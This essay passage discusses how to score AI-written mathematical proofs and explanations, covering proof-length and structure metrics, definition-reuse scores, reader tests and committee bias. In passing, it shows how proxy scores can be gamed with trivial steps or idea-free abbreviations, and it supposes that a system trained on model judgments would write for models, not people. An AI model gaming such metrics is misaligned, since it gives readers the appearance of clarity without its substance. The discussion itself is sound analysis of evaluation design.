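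Defining the levels would be hard because AI's abilities don't develop in a fixed order. Suppose that level 4 is explaining a proof well and level 5 is solving a problem that has been open for fifty years. In 2026 AI systems repeatedly solved such problems while often failing to explain proofs well. Bessis himself writes that "AI is at the same time superhuman and subhuman". Separate grades for proving, explaining and asking questions would describe such a system better than a single level, though companies would still advertise only the best grade.

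### Scoring proofs and testing readers

A score is usable for training only if it takes little compute to calculate. Proof length is the easiest choice. ProofOptimizer, a language model from 2025, learned to shorten Lean proofs by proposing shorter versions, which Lean then checked. It shortened AI-written proofs by 87% on a standard set of competition problems and by 57% on problems from the Putnam, a university competition.

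Shorter proofs are often easier to read, but the one-word proof of Euler's four-square identity explains nothing. ImProver, which Avigad helped to develop, can also optimize for structure, which it measures as the share of a proof's steps that explicitly state an intermediate fact. If two of ten steps do so, the score is 20%. Adding ten trivial facts, such as 4 = 2 + 2, would raise the score to 60% and make the proof worse.

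A developer could reward definitions with a score equal to the number of lines they save overall. Suppose a definition and its basic lemmas take 50 lines, and the definition shortens each of ten later proofs by 18 lines. Its score is 180 − 50 = 130. If only one proof used it, its score would be −32, so the method favours reusable concepts. But a one-line abbreviation that saves two lines in each of 100 proofs would score 199, although it contains no idea. The score would also not have reflected the value of Bessis's divided categories until other people had used them.

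Testing readers comes closer to measuring understanding. Stan Letovsky, who in the 1980s studied how programmers understand code, hopes that this kind of research could help with proofs, since Lean proofs resemble programs. His *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (2026) describes analysing transcripts of programmers who thought aloud while maintaining software. Researchers could record mathematicians thinking aloud as they read a proof and see where they get stuck.

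They could also set problems that a reader can't answer from memory. After Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, for example, they might ask for a proof that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. A reader who understood why we added 1 may think of multiplying the listed primes by 4 and subtracting 1. The result leaves remainder 3, so at least one of its prime factors does too, and that factor can't be on the list.

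A second question could be why the method fails for primes that leave remainder 1. If the list contains only 5, the natural attempt is 4 × 5 + 1 = 21. But 21 = 3 × 7, and both factors leave remainder 3, so this gives no new prime of the right kind.

To compare two explanations, researchers could randomly assign half of a group of students to read each one, then give all the students the same new problems. If 70 out of 100 students solve the problems after reading one explanation and 40 out of 100 after reading the other, the first is better for those students, even if a committee prefers the style of the second. The researchers would have to keep the problems secret, or authors would include the answers in their explanations. Testing a language model would be much cheaper than testing 200 students, but a system trained on the model's results would learn to write for language models, and people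 might not find its explanations any clearer.

### Taste and favouritism

Theorems give candidates some protection against favouritism because a committee can check them, whereas judgments of insight depend partly on taste. If committees gave more credit for exposition but still took the author's name into account, much of the new credit would go to mathematicians who already have plenty, such as Gowers.

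Bessis replies that taste was always involved. Somebody chose the Erdős problems and the Millennium problems, and only the correctness of a solution is objective. Litt makes a similar point when he imagines a computer that lists every consequence of the axioms. It would prove endless theorems, but nobody would care about most of them. So a committee that rewards a hard theorem has already judged that the question was worth answering.

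They are right, but theorems still limit the effect of prejudice. A hostile committee can easily call a candidate's definitions uninteresting, but it would find it much harder to dismiss her solution to a problem that its own members had failed to solve. Sanderson answers that avoiding subjective measures means avoiding the more human side of mathematics. That may justify accepting some unfairness, but it doesn't help the candidate who is treated unfairly.

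Committees could reduce the unfairness by hiding names, as First Proof does when its referees score exposition. They could also use tests like the one about primes, which don't depend on the reader admiring the author. Neither method works well in a field of 20 people, because they would recognize one another's writing and couldn't supply 200 readers for a test.

Experienced judges also have to relearn part of how they assess proofs. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, describe how mathematicians form a first impression of a proof from its "smell" before they check the details. A good sign is that the author knows which steps are crucial. AI can now imitate the appearance of a good proof, so this impression is less reliable. Klowden and Tao think asking the author to explain and defend the thinking behind the proof is still a useful test,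 though they expect AI might eventually pass that too.

Some work is hard to judge because too little time has passed, more than because the judges are poor. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Kepler, Newton, and the true nature of mathematical discovery*, an interview with Tao, begins with the history of astronomy, where it could take decades or longer to confirm that an idea was right. Copernicus had the better theory of the planets, but it did not at first make better predictions. Gowers's test requires hindsight, so a prize committee can apply it to work done twenty years ago, but a department cannot apply it when hiring somebody who finished a doctorate last summer.
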